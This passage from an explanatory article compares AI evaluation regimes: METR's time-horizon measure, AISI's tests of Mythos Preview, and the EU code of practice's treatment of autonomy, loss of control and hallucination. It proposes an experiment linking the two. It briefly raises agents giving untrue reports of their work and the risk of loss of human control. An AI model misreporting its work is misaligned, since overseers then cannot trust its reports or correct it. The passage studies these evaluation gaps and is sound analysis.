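METR's time horizon doesn't directly measure whether an agent's report of its work is true. The estimate of how much AI speeds up research comes closer to Anthropic's threshold. AISI's published work on Mythos Preview mainly concerned long simulated cyberattacks, where an agent's mistakes affect the result only if they stop the attack.

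Outside tests can still underestimate a model. The testers who gave Mythos Preview the unpublished research task had so little time that Anthropic treats the result as a lower bound. Outside testers also usually depend on the developer for early access and for information about how it trained the model.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further and specifies what a developer should examine. The voluntary code, published in July 2025, helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most advanced models agree to assess four kinds of large-scale risk, including loss of human control, and in most cases to have independent evaluators test the model.

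The code lists capabilities that are possible sources of such risk, including the ability to operate autonomously, to plan over long periods and to automate AI research. A separate list of propensities includes a tendency to hallucinate and a lack of reliable performance. Developers who follow the code therefore consider both autonomy and unreliability in the same assessment, which the three companies' research thresholds don't call for.

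But the code treats hallucination only as something that adds to risk, which implies that a model that hallucinates less is safer. A developer following the code could separately report lower hallucination as an improvement and greater autonomy as a concern, without asking whether one had contributed to the other. To find out, the developer could give two versions of a model the same long research tasks, with one version trained further to check its claims, and measure how much each finishes and how much human checking each needs.
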